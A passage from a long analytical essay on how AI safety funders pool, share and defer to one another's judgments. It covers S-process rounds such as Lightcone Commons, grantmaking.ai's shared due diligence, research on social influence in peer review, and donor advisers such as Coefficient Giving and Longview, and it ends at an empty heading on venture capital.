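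Hiding the rankings for longer would prevent funders and evaluators from spotting someone who pretends not to want a project. The first versions should probably stay hidden, and the final ones should be open.

Discussion has the same benefits and risks here as on a pooled fund's panel. Habryka encourages evaluators to argue with one another in writing and in recorded debates. Funders can watch the debates too, so a confident speaker may sway both funders and other evaluators.

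### Paying evaluators by the money they attract

An earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, paid each of its five evaluators a flat $20,000, according to *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* A Lightcone Commons evaluator has to direct $1 million to earn as much, and one who directs $12 million earns $240,000.

The fee gives good evaluators a reason to take part and explain themselves well, but also a reason to recommend what funders already like. If an evaluator finds a promising project that most funders would think strange, putting it near the top of the order could cost the evaluator money. The grant officers in the reputation model copied their colleagues for much the same reason.

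In a second essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators who compete for a funder's money will say what the funder wants to hear, perhaps more than a foundation's staff would. Habryka replied that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so have a reason to present a united front to the funder. He said that competing evaluators criticise one another's recommendations, which helps the funder notice mistakes.

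Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the funders' preferences differ. If they want very different things, an evaluator can do well by serving a few of them and disagreeing with everyone else. If they have similar tastes, all the evaluators have a reason to please the same people.

Some evaluators also need grants for their own organisations. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) published an update on Lightcone Commons alongside an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he helps. Funders need to know about such interests before they follow someone's advice, and he was open about his. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) proposed stronger reporting of conflicts of interest and suggested prediction markets, where people bet on whether each Lightcone evaluator will fail to declare an important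 one.

### When funders defer to the same few people

At least seven evaluators had agreed to join the first round by July. A funder who spends the recommended ten hours choosing among them has less than an hour and a half for each. Many busy donors will probably follow an evaluator whose name they already know, or the one who did best in a debate that all the donors watched.

Suppose five evaluators direct 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the money. To find how many equal evaluators that is worth, square each share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total:

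1 / (0.6² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.40 = 2.5

The money is as concentrated as if 2.5 evaluators had shared it equally. If the leading evaluator misjudges a whole area of research, the mistake affects how 60% of the money is allocated. However many donors divide their money in these proportions, they still have the equivalent of 2.5 evaluators.

| Leading evaluator's share | Share of each of the other four | Equivalent number of equal evaluators |
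|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5 |
| 40% | 15% | 4 |
| 60% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 100% | none | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If they are correlated, the number falls further, to 1 / (H + r(1 − H)), where H is the sum of the squared shares and r is the average correlation between errors. Suppose each evaluator follows the staff's star ratings half the time, and the ratings are about as accurate as the evaluators. Then r is 0.25, as in the earlier example of an opinion leader. If one evaluator has a 60% share and the other four have 10% each, the five are equivalent to only 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, independent evaluators.

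Some of the links between participants are easy to see. Caleb Parikh, one of the evaluators, ran both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, so two of the eight funders had the same manager. Another evaluator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation whose president, Nate Soares, was also an evaluator. Soares and Mowshowitz were evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round too, so an applicant they underrated there could face them again at Lightcone Commons. Tallinn is a major funder of both.

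Funders may still be right to concentrate their money. If one evaluator is much better than the rest, spreading the money evenly would pay for worse projects. It matters whether each funder reached that view separately and whether it still holds for the next dollar.

Funding orders help with that second point. Once an evaluator directs $12 million of a $20 million round, another $1 million will go to projects that this evaluator ranked below the first $12 million. The same $1 million could instead fund the third million on another evaluator's list. A funder who thinks the leading evaluator is somewhat better should therefore often still give the extra money to the other evaluator. Funders can see this in the platform's simulation, but only if they look at what their own money would add instead of which evaluator is best overall.

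Funders can also limit concentration by running two panels. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time, with similar applicants but different evaluators. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. A single donor can therefore get two separate sets of judgments, but must pay more evaluators.

### What a foundation can do that a grant round cannot

Stein-Perlman compared the S-process with giving money to a foundation and letting its staff decide. He did not claim to know which was better. He thought most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's problems came from how it ran its rounds, and he was tentatively excited about Habryka's version. But he listed several things that are easier for a foundation.

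A foundation can influence the organisations it supports, for example by offering a lab $1 million on condition that the lab gives up a risky project. An evaluator in a grant round can usually only tell the lab their preference, and the lab can't know how much money that evaluator will direct next time. For the same reason, an evaluator can't credibly promise support for three years.

A foundation can also work in private, whereas many people see each application in a joint round. By default, Lightcone Commons shows applications to all its funders, evaluators and people with budgets for fast grants, any of whom may consult outsiders. Applicants can leave out sensitive details and ask evaluators to contact them. That works for a single confidential fact, but less well for a project that has to remain secret.

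Funders also need to remember what happened in earlier years, which a foundation can do by making one employee responsible for following an organisation. Stein-Perlman wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has "no institutional knowledge". The fund's operator called this an overstatement, pointing to its returning evaluators, its paid staff, and the 30 to 40 people who make speculation grants. Habryka thought a process like his could keep such knowledge much better than Coefficient does, though he admitted this was largely unproven.

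An evaluator who follows the same lab for five years knows more about it, but may become attached to it or keep repeating an early misjudgment. New evaluators have to learn about the lab from scratch, but they sometimes notice what the experienced ones missed. A round that includes both can get some of the advantages of each, provided that the newcomers write down their opinions before they read the existing notes.

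Commenters added that a foundation can also initiate projects by deciding that someone should build a certain tool, finding the right person and offering them the money. One grantmaker who does this reported that each such grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. Few people will spend that long without knowing whether they will have any money to offer. Habryka lets evaluators recommend projects that never applied, and his longer appointments give them time to search, but their budgets still depend on what funders decide at the end of each round.

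## Shared due diligence and open evaluations

Funders can share what they learn about applicants while keeping their money and decisions separate. Some of this information is safe to share because people soon discover any mistakes in it. A mistaken opinion of someone's research is harder to correct, since other funders may act on it long before anyone finds out it was wrong.

### Four layers of information

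Due diligence ranges from checking facts that anyone can look up to forming an opinion of the work.

| What funders share | What sharing saves | How a mistake spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity and fraud checks | Repeated searches of the same registers | Every funder holds up a payment, or pays a fraudster |
| Budget, runway and other funding | Repeated emails and accidental double funding | Every funder thinks the project has enough money, or too little |
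| References and past results | Referees' time | One referee's grudge or favour reaches every funder |
| Scores and verdicts | Most of the work of evaluation | Later funders turn down a good project because the first one did |

An error about an applicant's tax status does little damage, because the applicant can correct it with a certificate and it doesn't change how funders judge the research. An undetected fraud does more damage. Suppose ten funders want to back a fraudster, and each check has an independent 5% chance of missing the fraud. Sharing a single check leaves a 5% chance that all ten pay, while separate checks leave a 40% chance that at least one does. The average loss is the same, so ten separate checks help only if the funders who find the fraud warn the rest in time. Two checks by different people, shared with all ten funders, cut the chance of any loss to 0.25%.

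Funders can also leave legal checks until last. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund starts due diligence only after its managers have approved a grant, so it doesn't have to check applicants they reject.

*Runway* is how long an organisation can keep going on the money it has. A group with $120,000 that spends $30,000 a month has a runway of four months, but if its profile is three months old, it has only one month left. An error in this figure can lead every funder to stay away, though the applicant can correct it with one email. Other funding is easier to track because Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, though it can't include unpublished grants. A profile could also show that a project has raised $200,000 of the $300,000 it needs without revealing which donors liked it.

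Sharing references saves referees from repeating themselves, but ten funders who read the same referee's comments still have only one person's opinion. Publishing the names of referees already asked would help the next funder call a different one.

Sharing verdicts saves the most work but is also the riskiest. The five independent funders in the earlier example all missed a good project 0.24% of the time. If the first funder's rejection is public and each of the other four adopts it half the time, the chance that a good project gets no funding rises to about 5%. If they always adopt it, the chance is 30%, the same as with the first funder alone.

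### What grantmaking.ai shares

The public database grantmaking.ai covers most of these layers. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, pays for it. Matt Brooks, who leads its development, explained the plan in *We're building grantmaking.ai*. The team drafts a profile of every organisation, researcher and fund from public sources. Those profiled can then take over their profiles and add their runway, fundraising goals and the status of their other applications. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks with explanations, and other users comment and endorse.

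The site's first grant round, in July 2026, had three reviewers: Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader and donor. Applicants agreed to report any money they received from elsewhere during the round, and successful ones agreed to publish short quarterly updates. Those updates could be the most useful part of the round for other funders, because public news about results can overturn a mistaken consensus.

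Brooks wants a newcomer with $500,000 to be able to quickly find 15 projects that "multiple people I trust think are excellent and still need funding". A new donor without contacts currently has to choose between doing an enormous amount of work and giving the money to an established fund. Spending an hour on each of the first round's 581 applications would take about 15 working weeks, and experienced grantmakers share much of what they think only in private conversations.

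A donor who counts the names behind a grant will treat them as separate pieces of evidence, and they may not be. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes how four people with personal grant budgets gave a total of $143,200 in late 2023 to Jesse Hoogland and the team that became Timaeus, an AI safety research group. The four included Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS; Kidd, who runs MATS; and Abramovitch. Manifund considers this grant an ideal case because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors did not. The grant may well have been excellent, but a newcomer who saw four names on a profile could not tell how much of their confidence came from the same source.

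Early endorsements can also attract later ones. If users look first at the projects with the most support, a project that gets two early endorsements will draw more readers than an equally good one with none. The first round set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to grant to projects they chose. Such a prize encourages people to do their own research if it rewards comments that add evidence, but to agree with the crowd if it rewards popularity.

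Reviewers in that round could see one another's scores. In the comments on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, Ethan Cole warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on recognisable names, and suggested collecting initial views in private. Brooks agreed with the concern and replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but had decided against it for that round.

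The team had also changed its mind about openness. In April, Brooks promised that all applications and reviews would be public, but by the time the round opened, applicants could keep some details private, and donors could ask the team for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders. Private comments let reviewers and funders be candid, but people tend to praise in public and express doubts in private, so a donor who reads only the public page may get too favourable a picture. Brooks acknowledged that poor reviews might help harmful projects get money, that public criticism might hurt people, and that the site might turn into a popularity contest, but he thought all three risks were manageable.

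### Applications that travel between funders

An application is one of the safest things for funders to share because it contains the applicant's case but no funder's opinion of it. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, and lets applicants edit the imported copies. EA Funds has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. On grantmaking.ai, people can paste in what they wrote for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

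The idea is older than these platforms. The EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors that started in 2018, shared its applications with other funders unless the applicant opted out. Its organiser pointed out that if three funders each receive applications from five different projects, sharing would let each funder choose from 15 projects instead of five. But negotiations over sharing and work on a related platform delayed the group's public call for applications by many months. The organiser said that the group's donors had not yet funded anyone who applied through its form. Funders today have better software, but they still have to agree on who can see which information.

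A referral can leave an applicant with only one judge, even though it looks like sharing. When the blogger Scott Alexander ran his first ACX Grants round, he sent every application connected with AI to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more money and experience, and did not consider them further, according to a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Long Term Future Fund*. This was a sensible division of labour for a busy person, but each applicant would have had two chances if he had also assessed the applications himself. The fund itself seldom referred applicants elsewhere. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 grants paid in the 16 months to April 2023, and two that the fund had referred to other funders.

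### Should a rejection travel too?

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that other funders too often fail to ask whether the fund has already rejected a project, and why. Many of the rejected projects in that post later got money elsewhere. Adverse selection occurs because good projects find funding quickly and stop looking, which leaves a larger share of bad projects among those still looking.

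With the numbers from the earlier examples, a newcomer who finds positive evidence thinks the project has a 70% chance of being good. But if another funder has already turned it down based on independent evidence, the true chance is 50%.

Publishing the rejection would correct that mistake but could cause another. After three independent rejections, a project has only a 7% chance of being good. If the second and third funders merely followed the first, the chance is still 30%. The applicant's record looks the same in both cases, so each new rejection makes the next one easier to justify.

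Funders can even copy a rejection that has not happened yet. In results read out on the SSC Podcast, Alexander said some of his reviewers reasoned that a very capable applicant must also have applied to a better-suited funder. They concluded that if the applicant still needed the money, the other funder must have said no, and that they should reject the applicant too.

Software could make this routine. Manival, an AI tool for assessing grant applications, searches the web for evidence on criteria the user chooses and turns it into a score. One of its developers at Manifund suggested that a user worried about adverse selection could have it look for signs that Open Philanthropy had once funded a project and later declined to fund it again. The developer also doubted that adverse selection wastes much money compared with the gains from funding more good projects. A commenter replied that donors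 should still consult professional grantmakers when the grant is large, the organisation has been around for a while or the project is risky.

For a $20,000 study, a funder loses little by ignoring earlier rejections and trusting its own judgment. For a project that could do serious harm, the funder should ask what other funders found, but only after writing down its own view.

### What happens when people can see others' ratings

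In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, they saw the average answer on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and no answers from others on the rest. When they could see other people's answers, their estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became hardly any more accurate. A panel of reviewers who have read one another's scores may likewise look more certain than it should.

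Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and had them estimate quantities three times, the first time independently. In some groups, each person then saw the average guess of four others. In other groups, everyone saw the guess of one central person. The groups without a centre became more accurate because people whose first guess was close to the truth changed it less, which pulled the average in the right direction. The groups with a centre moved towards the central person's guess, and improved only when that brought them closer to the truth.

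Seeing other opinions can help if everyone makes an independent guess first and nobody dominates. But the benefit depends on the best-informed people also being the ones who revise their guesses least. That may not be true in grantmaking, where a reviewer can be very sure of a mistaken theory.

At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can read that assessment before they add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. Suppose the threshold is 2.75, the investigator gives a project 4, and three colleagues would each have given it 2. The average is 2.5 and the project fails. If reading the assessment moves each colleague a third of the way towards the investigator's score, the average becomes 3 and the project passes. The colleagues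 may have learned something from the assessment, which is the point of having an investigator, or they may have just deferred to it, and nobody can tell which without the scores they would have given before reading it.

A single vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing website one fake vote, up or down, as soon as they appeared. The first person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a fake upvote than if it was untouched, and fake upvotes raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers voted the comments back up.

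Grant reviewers seem to react the opposite way. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 369 experts to assess 97 research proposals in two real grant competitions. After the experts had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them other scores, randomly chosen to be higher or lower than their own. Experts cut their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones, and they looked for weaknesses after seeing the lower scores. A reviewer who backs a failure may look foolish, whereas website users had nothing to lose by helping an unfairly treated comment. AI safety grantmakers are much more like these experts than like the website's users, so an early low score is probably a greater danger than an early high one.

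### What discussion does to grant panels

*'Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health formed four panels to discuss and score applications from the same pool. After discussion, reviewers in the same panel agreed more than before, but the panels agreed less with one another. Recordings of the meetings suggest this was partly because each panel developed its own scoring standard. Reviewers challenged colleagues whose scores did not fit their comments, and worked out together what a given score should mean.

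Fogelholm, Leppinen and colleagues (2012) found no gain from discussion either, in *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals*. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels' agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was also 0.23 when the researchers ignored the discussion and averaged each panel's written scores.

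Panels can agree and still be wrong, and neither study followed the projects to see which panel had judged better. But if discussion mainly made reviewers more accurate, separate panels should have moved closer together. A donor should therefore be wary when a fund cites its panel's unanimity, and should ask whether the reviewers agreed before they met.

### When and how to release an evaluation

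As in a pooled fund or a joint round, the easiest protection is for reviewers to save their own scores before seeing anyone else's. The EA Angel Group's organiser recommended this, and the experiment by Becker and colleagues supports it. Software can enforce the rule with a single setting. Reviewers should still share facts immediately, so that nobody spends a day on an application that a colleague knows to be fraudulent. The rule does not correct for habits that reviewers share. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* warns that if every grantmaker relies on signals such as a famous university or a friend's recommendation, they will all overlook the same talented people.

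Scores should also come with reasons, and the reasons with their sources. A commenter who tried Manival on an applicant they knew was surprised by the low score. The tool had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although there was plenty. The commenter could spot the mistake only because the tool gave a reason. If it had given only a number, other funders might have used the score without discovering the mistake.

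Some grantmakers already say when they are relying on other people's judgment. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to an AI safety group in Sydney through Manifund, wrote that his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues" and named one of them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report, Oliver Habryka wrote that he had engaged relatively little with grantee Vanessa Kosoy's central research agenda and was "substantially deferring to other people". Readers of these notes can avoid counting the writer and the people he relied on as separate supporters. A platform could require every reviewer to choose between "I examined the work" and "I am relying on someone else", and then count only the reviewers who chose the first option.

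Machine-generated assessments need the same labels. Manival can imitate how a particular grantmaker might assess a project, and its developers demonstrated this with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They warned that a simulated score might differ from the person's actual view. If someone forwards the score without that warning, other funders could mistake it for a real endorsement.

Showing only endorsements can mislead as much as showing copied ones. In the earlier example, three independent endorsements gave a project a 93% chance. That falls to 70% if two other reviewers studied the project just as carefully and would have turned it down. A profile should show how many people assessed the project and how their scores varied, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone was lukewarm or that half rated the project very high and half very low. But low scores seem to sway other reviewers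 more than high ones, so the profile should show dissent only after everyone has scored.

Opinions about a grantee go out of date, as do figures for its bank balance. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold, a forecasting site. Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the grant, published his notes from March 2022 with a postscript from June 2023. He was pleased with the team's progress when he wrote the notes. By the postscript he was still broadly glad that Manifold existed, but more confused about the value of the grant, partly because money had become scarcer. Someone who read only the notes or only the postscript would misunderstand his view.

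Rejections need dates even more, because projects change in response to them. Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, turned Manifold down too. Lightcone Commons plans to let evaluators see comments from earlier rounds, which saves work but could leave applicants judged on a plan they dropped a year ago. It could hide old verdicts until the new evaluator has scored the new plan. People also carry verdicts from one fund to another, and software can't date those. The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they regularly advise new funds.

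### Confidentiality and the right to correct the record

Funders can't publish every reason they have. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, most rejections of projects within a fund's scope are about the applicant personally, or how well they suit the project. Publishing such reasons would mean publishing opinions about named people. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager called this frequently imprudent, impractical or even unethical. Some of the information came in confidence, writing it up takes time, and fear of public criticism could deter good people from applying.

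Some successful applicants want privacy too. According to the fund's 2023 report, 52 grantees, accounting for roughly one grant in six, asked for no public write-up. Someone leaving a job at an AI company, for instance, may not want their employer to find out from a database. Brooks has said that grantmaking.ai will leave out anyone who asks. Applicants to Lightcone Commons have less control. Its *Apply for funding* warns that funders and evaluators may publicly reveal that somebody applied, and that evaluators may publish their whole ranking, with each project's name and the amount it received on their recommendation. If a project is near the bottom of a published ranking, the next funder it approaches may already have seen that ranking.

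Funders can share different parts of an evaluation with different readers. They can usually publish an applicant's legal status and the size of its funding gap. They can share their reasons and scores with funders who have already recorded their own, and whoever spoke to a referee can keep the referee's name private.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to fix, though. Applicants can edit their applications on Lightcone Commons at any time and take over their profiles on grantmaking.ai, but they can't correct private comments about them. If a private comment wrongly blames someone for a failed project, that person may be rejected by one funder after another and never learn why.

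The EA Angel Group had a good partial answer. About every three weeks, it gave applicants a summary, without names, of how the donors' discussion of their proposal was going, and applicants could reply with further details. Before releasing an evaluation, platforms could similarly send the applicant its factual claims, allow a week for corrections and attach any reply. The evaluator would have to correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but could still hold a low opinion of the applicant. People in the European Union and Britain also have a legal right, with exceptions, to see and correct the personal data that organisations hold about them, so evaluators there should assume that applicants may read their notes.

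Complaints of misconduct are the hardest information to share, because even a summary may reveal who complained. A funder can keep the complaint off the platform and ask others to phone before making a grant. But a "call us first" note on one applicant's profile makes that applicant look suspect, and the applicant has no way to answer it. Funders can avoid this by phoning an applicant's previous funders before every large grant.

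## Donor forums, advisers and lead funders

Donors who keep their money separate and make their own decisions can still end up with the same opinion if they attend the same meetings, ask the same adviser, or wait to see what one respected funder does.

### What donors tell one another

Suppose six donors hold a monthly call. One plans to give a lab $200,000. Another has learned that the lab needs $500,000 and has raised $150,000. A third had lunch with a former employee and thinks the director is hard to work for. After the call, all six know that the lab will still need $150,000 after the planned grant, so they are unlikely to give it more than it can use. The other five have also heard the former employee's complaint second-hand, and any of the six may repeat it.

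The plan and the funding gap are fairly safe to share, though the plan also reveals that one donor likes the lab. The complaint is riskier in conversation than on a platform, because nobody records where it started and the director never gets to answer it. Donors can also misread silence. If the person who knows most about the subject doesn't offer money, the others may take that as a no, when she may have already spent her budget.

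Such impressions can spread quickly because the field is small. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Most funding opportunities are hidden in insider networks, private emails and Slack channels, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*. New donors also have to deal with people who want their money. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems* imagines a new donor who works 60 to 80 hours a week and wonders which of the friendly people at a house party will pitch to them next week. Donors who can't trust what they hear must spend more time checking it, and those who feel misled may give less the following year.

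Newsletters can publish some of the same information. Manifund's bulletin lists funders' budgets, staff and deadlines, so a reader can find out which funders have stopped taking applications without learning what anyone thinks of an applicant.

### Forums with a public record

AI safety donors mostly talk in private. No regular donor forum appears to publish its membership, discussions or what its members later funded.

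In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Greg Colbourn proposed a group of four to six donors who would each commit about $100,000 over 2024. He had already given more than $150,000 to projects with that aim and felt isolated doing it. The donors would share a monthly call and a group chat but donate separately. To stop members waiting for one another, he suggested a version of the S-process, or ranking each successive $10,000 to each project. The post does not record whether the circle ever met. Its members would all have agreed from the start that AI development should slow down, so they would probably have caught one another's mistakes about particular projects more easily than a mistake about the goal.

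Forums in neighbouring fields are a little more open. GitLab Foundation's *AI Funder Roundtable*, for funders who want AI to increase economic opportunity, lists sharing potential grantees and due diligence among its goals. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy's nuclear team held a summit for philanthropists, including signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Neither example is much evidence of how AI safety donors influence one another.

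### Coefficient Giving's advice

More is public about advisers. Coefficient Giving offers free advice to people who donate at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, and in October 2025 it was advising more than 20 donors in the field. Some clients start with a reading list or months of meetings with experts, which Coefficient's *Partner With Us* calls a learning journey. Others go straight to a list of suggested grants. Clients can pay the grantees themselves or let Coefficient handle the contracts and reporting. Coefficient's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions one private donor who chooses AI safety grants case by case.

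Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. It is unclear how much of that outside money went to AI safety. Alexander Berger told the Associated Press that Coefficient would be "a little bit more opinionated" than other consultants about where a dollar goes furthest. The interview became The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025).

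According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), when outside donors ask Coefficient for advice, it can typically offer them grants that it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding is the last dollars Good Ventures spends, on grants that only just seem worth making. If this claim is right, $1 million given on Coefficient's advice does as much good as another $2 million to $5 million in Good Ventures' AI safety budget.

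The best reason for believing this is that Good Ventures chooses not to fund some projects that Coefficient's staff think are excellent, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. An outside donor can therefore make a very good grant that Good Ventures chose not to make.

Some organisations also need money from particular people. A group working on European policy benefits from having European funders, and many of Coefficient's top grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. For a grantee with a limit of about half, each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. That looks like a doubling, but Good Ventures' extra dollar comes out of its other grants. If a dollar to this grantee does v times as much good as a marginal dollar, the outside donor's dollar adds

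v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1.

A grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal one gives a multiple of 2, and one three times as good gives a multiple of 5. These are the two ends of the claimed range, though Coefficient doesn't say it used such a calculation. If the grantee is only as good as the marginal one, the match adds nothing. If it is half as good, the outside donor's dollar does no net good, because it pulls Good Ventures' money away from something better.

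Coefficient gives two more reasons, which are better arguments for having new funders than for the multiple. First, other donors can correct its blind spots. Coefficient admits it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund started in 2023, was already making grants there. But this is weak support for the multiple, because Coefficient can't recommend a project whose value it has failed to see. Second, AI safety gets too little money, with climate philanthropy roughly 20 times as large. That makes all AI safety grants more valuable, including Good Ventures' own, so it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar should do more than one from Good Ventures.

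The estimate is more than a year old and rests on Coefficient's judgment of both sides of the comparison, since the article contains no calculation. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If the extra money is going to weaker projects, the marginal grant has become worse and the multiple may have risen. If other new donors have already funded the best projects that Good Ventures leaves, the multiple may have fallen. A donor would do better to ask why Good Ventures isn't funding the particular grant they are considering.

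### Longview and the other advisers

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, moves most of its money through recommendations to major donors. It also runs its own funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

Longview Philanthropy's staff first list the main premises behind a grant and the ways it might fail, then try to settle the questions these raise. According to its *Grantmaking*, Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of the team think it exceptional. Donors get a written report with the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve, which they can later compare with what happened.

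The two-person rule becomes less strict as more people study a project. Suppose each staff member, like the funders in earlier examples, approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If two people study a project and both must approve it, 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones pass. If ten people study it and any two approvals are enough, nearly all good projects pass, but so do 85% of bad ones.

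Longview Philanthropy is closing its public Emerging Challenges Fund to concentrate on advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed to the fund, which had granted over $3.5 million. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview refers these donors to another charity's Risks and Resilience Fund, which has given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Anyone who had split a donation between the two funds to get separate judgments would have sent money from both halves to the same managers.

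Medium-sized donors in particular have trouble getting a second opinion. Longview wants advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year, so someone with $500,000 qualifies for Coefficient's advice but probably not for Longview's. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names the Astralis Foundation as another organisation well placed to receive money from AI safety donors. But Manifund reports that Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, which rules out Anthropic's staff.

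The advisers also have ties to one another. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a £900,000 grant towards Longview's running costs (*Longview Philanthropy General Support 2023*). It also refers donors to Longview's funds and to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. JueYan Zhang, who runs that fund, sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Coefficient describes Longview and Zhang's fund as independent of it, and there is no public evidence that it has tried to influence their choices. Even so, a donor who wants a second opinion should be careful about relying on the first adviser's referral.

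### Ten donors with one adviser

Suppose ten donors each give $1 million a year on the same adviser's recommendations. If the adviser overrates graduates of a certain training programme, all ten portfolios will contain too many of them, even if each donor gets a different list. A good adviser will vary the lists. Coefficient Giving, for example, chooses what to suggest to each partner according to where that partner's money would add most. In a public database, the ten donors would therefore look more independent than ten who all backed one lab.

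Donors can reject recommendations, which helps with some mistakes. The table uses the same 70% and 30% for the advisers and each donor.

| How ten donors choose | Good projects with at least one backer | Bad projects with at least one backer |
|---|---|---|
| They search and judge separately | almost 100% | 97% |
| All accept everything one adviser recommends | 70% | 30% |
| Each judges one adviser's recommendations separately | 70% | 29% |
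| Five follow one adviser and five follow another | 91% | 51% |

Judging the recommendations has more effect than the third row shows, because a bad project on the list gets money from three donors on average instead of ten. But the adviser has already left out 30% of the good projects. Donors can't find those by reading the list more carefully, though a second adviser can recommend them.

The adviser's judgment may come from very few people. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This helped it approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. If Coefficient handles its recommendations to outside donors the same way, two people's views could decide where all ten donors' money goes. The Associated Press reported that Berger does not expect Coefficient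 to become overwhelmingly dominant.

### Why a busy donor may be right to follow

A donor with a demanding job may make worse decisions alone. Anna McKelvey, who gives mainly through funds shared with other donors, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this way "we don't do double work". In the Chronicle's *Philanthropy Advising Is a 'Wild West'* (2025), advisers say lack of time is the main thing stopping their clients from giving more. Delaying grants also does harm. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written from inside Coefficient, warns that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

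Suppose half of all projects are good, and an adviser is right about them 80% of the time and a newcomer 55%. If the adviser likes a project and the newcomer doesn't, it still has a 77% chance of being good (odds of 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 to 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11), so the newcomer should follow the adviser.

Suppose ten newcomers look at the project separately and none likes it. Their weak opinions multiply the odds by (0.45 / 0.55)^10, or about 0.13, which moves them from the adviser's 4 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against, a 35% chance that the project is good. Seven such donors are enough to outweigh the adviser. Yet each donor, acting alone, would sensibly have deferred, and the group would have funded the project without finding out that nobody in it agreed with the adviser. Deferring does the least damage if donors first write down what they would have done, even if they spend only ten minutes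 on it, and somebody collects the answers.

The donor also has to pick a good adviser, which isn't easy. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy, people in the business complain that anyone can call themselves a philanthropy adviser and that there are no benchmarks for good advice. A newcomer who can't judge projects may be no better at judging advisers, and will probably choose the one that friends use.

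### What venture capital shows about lead funders

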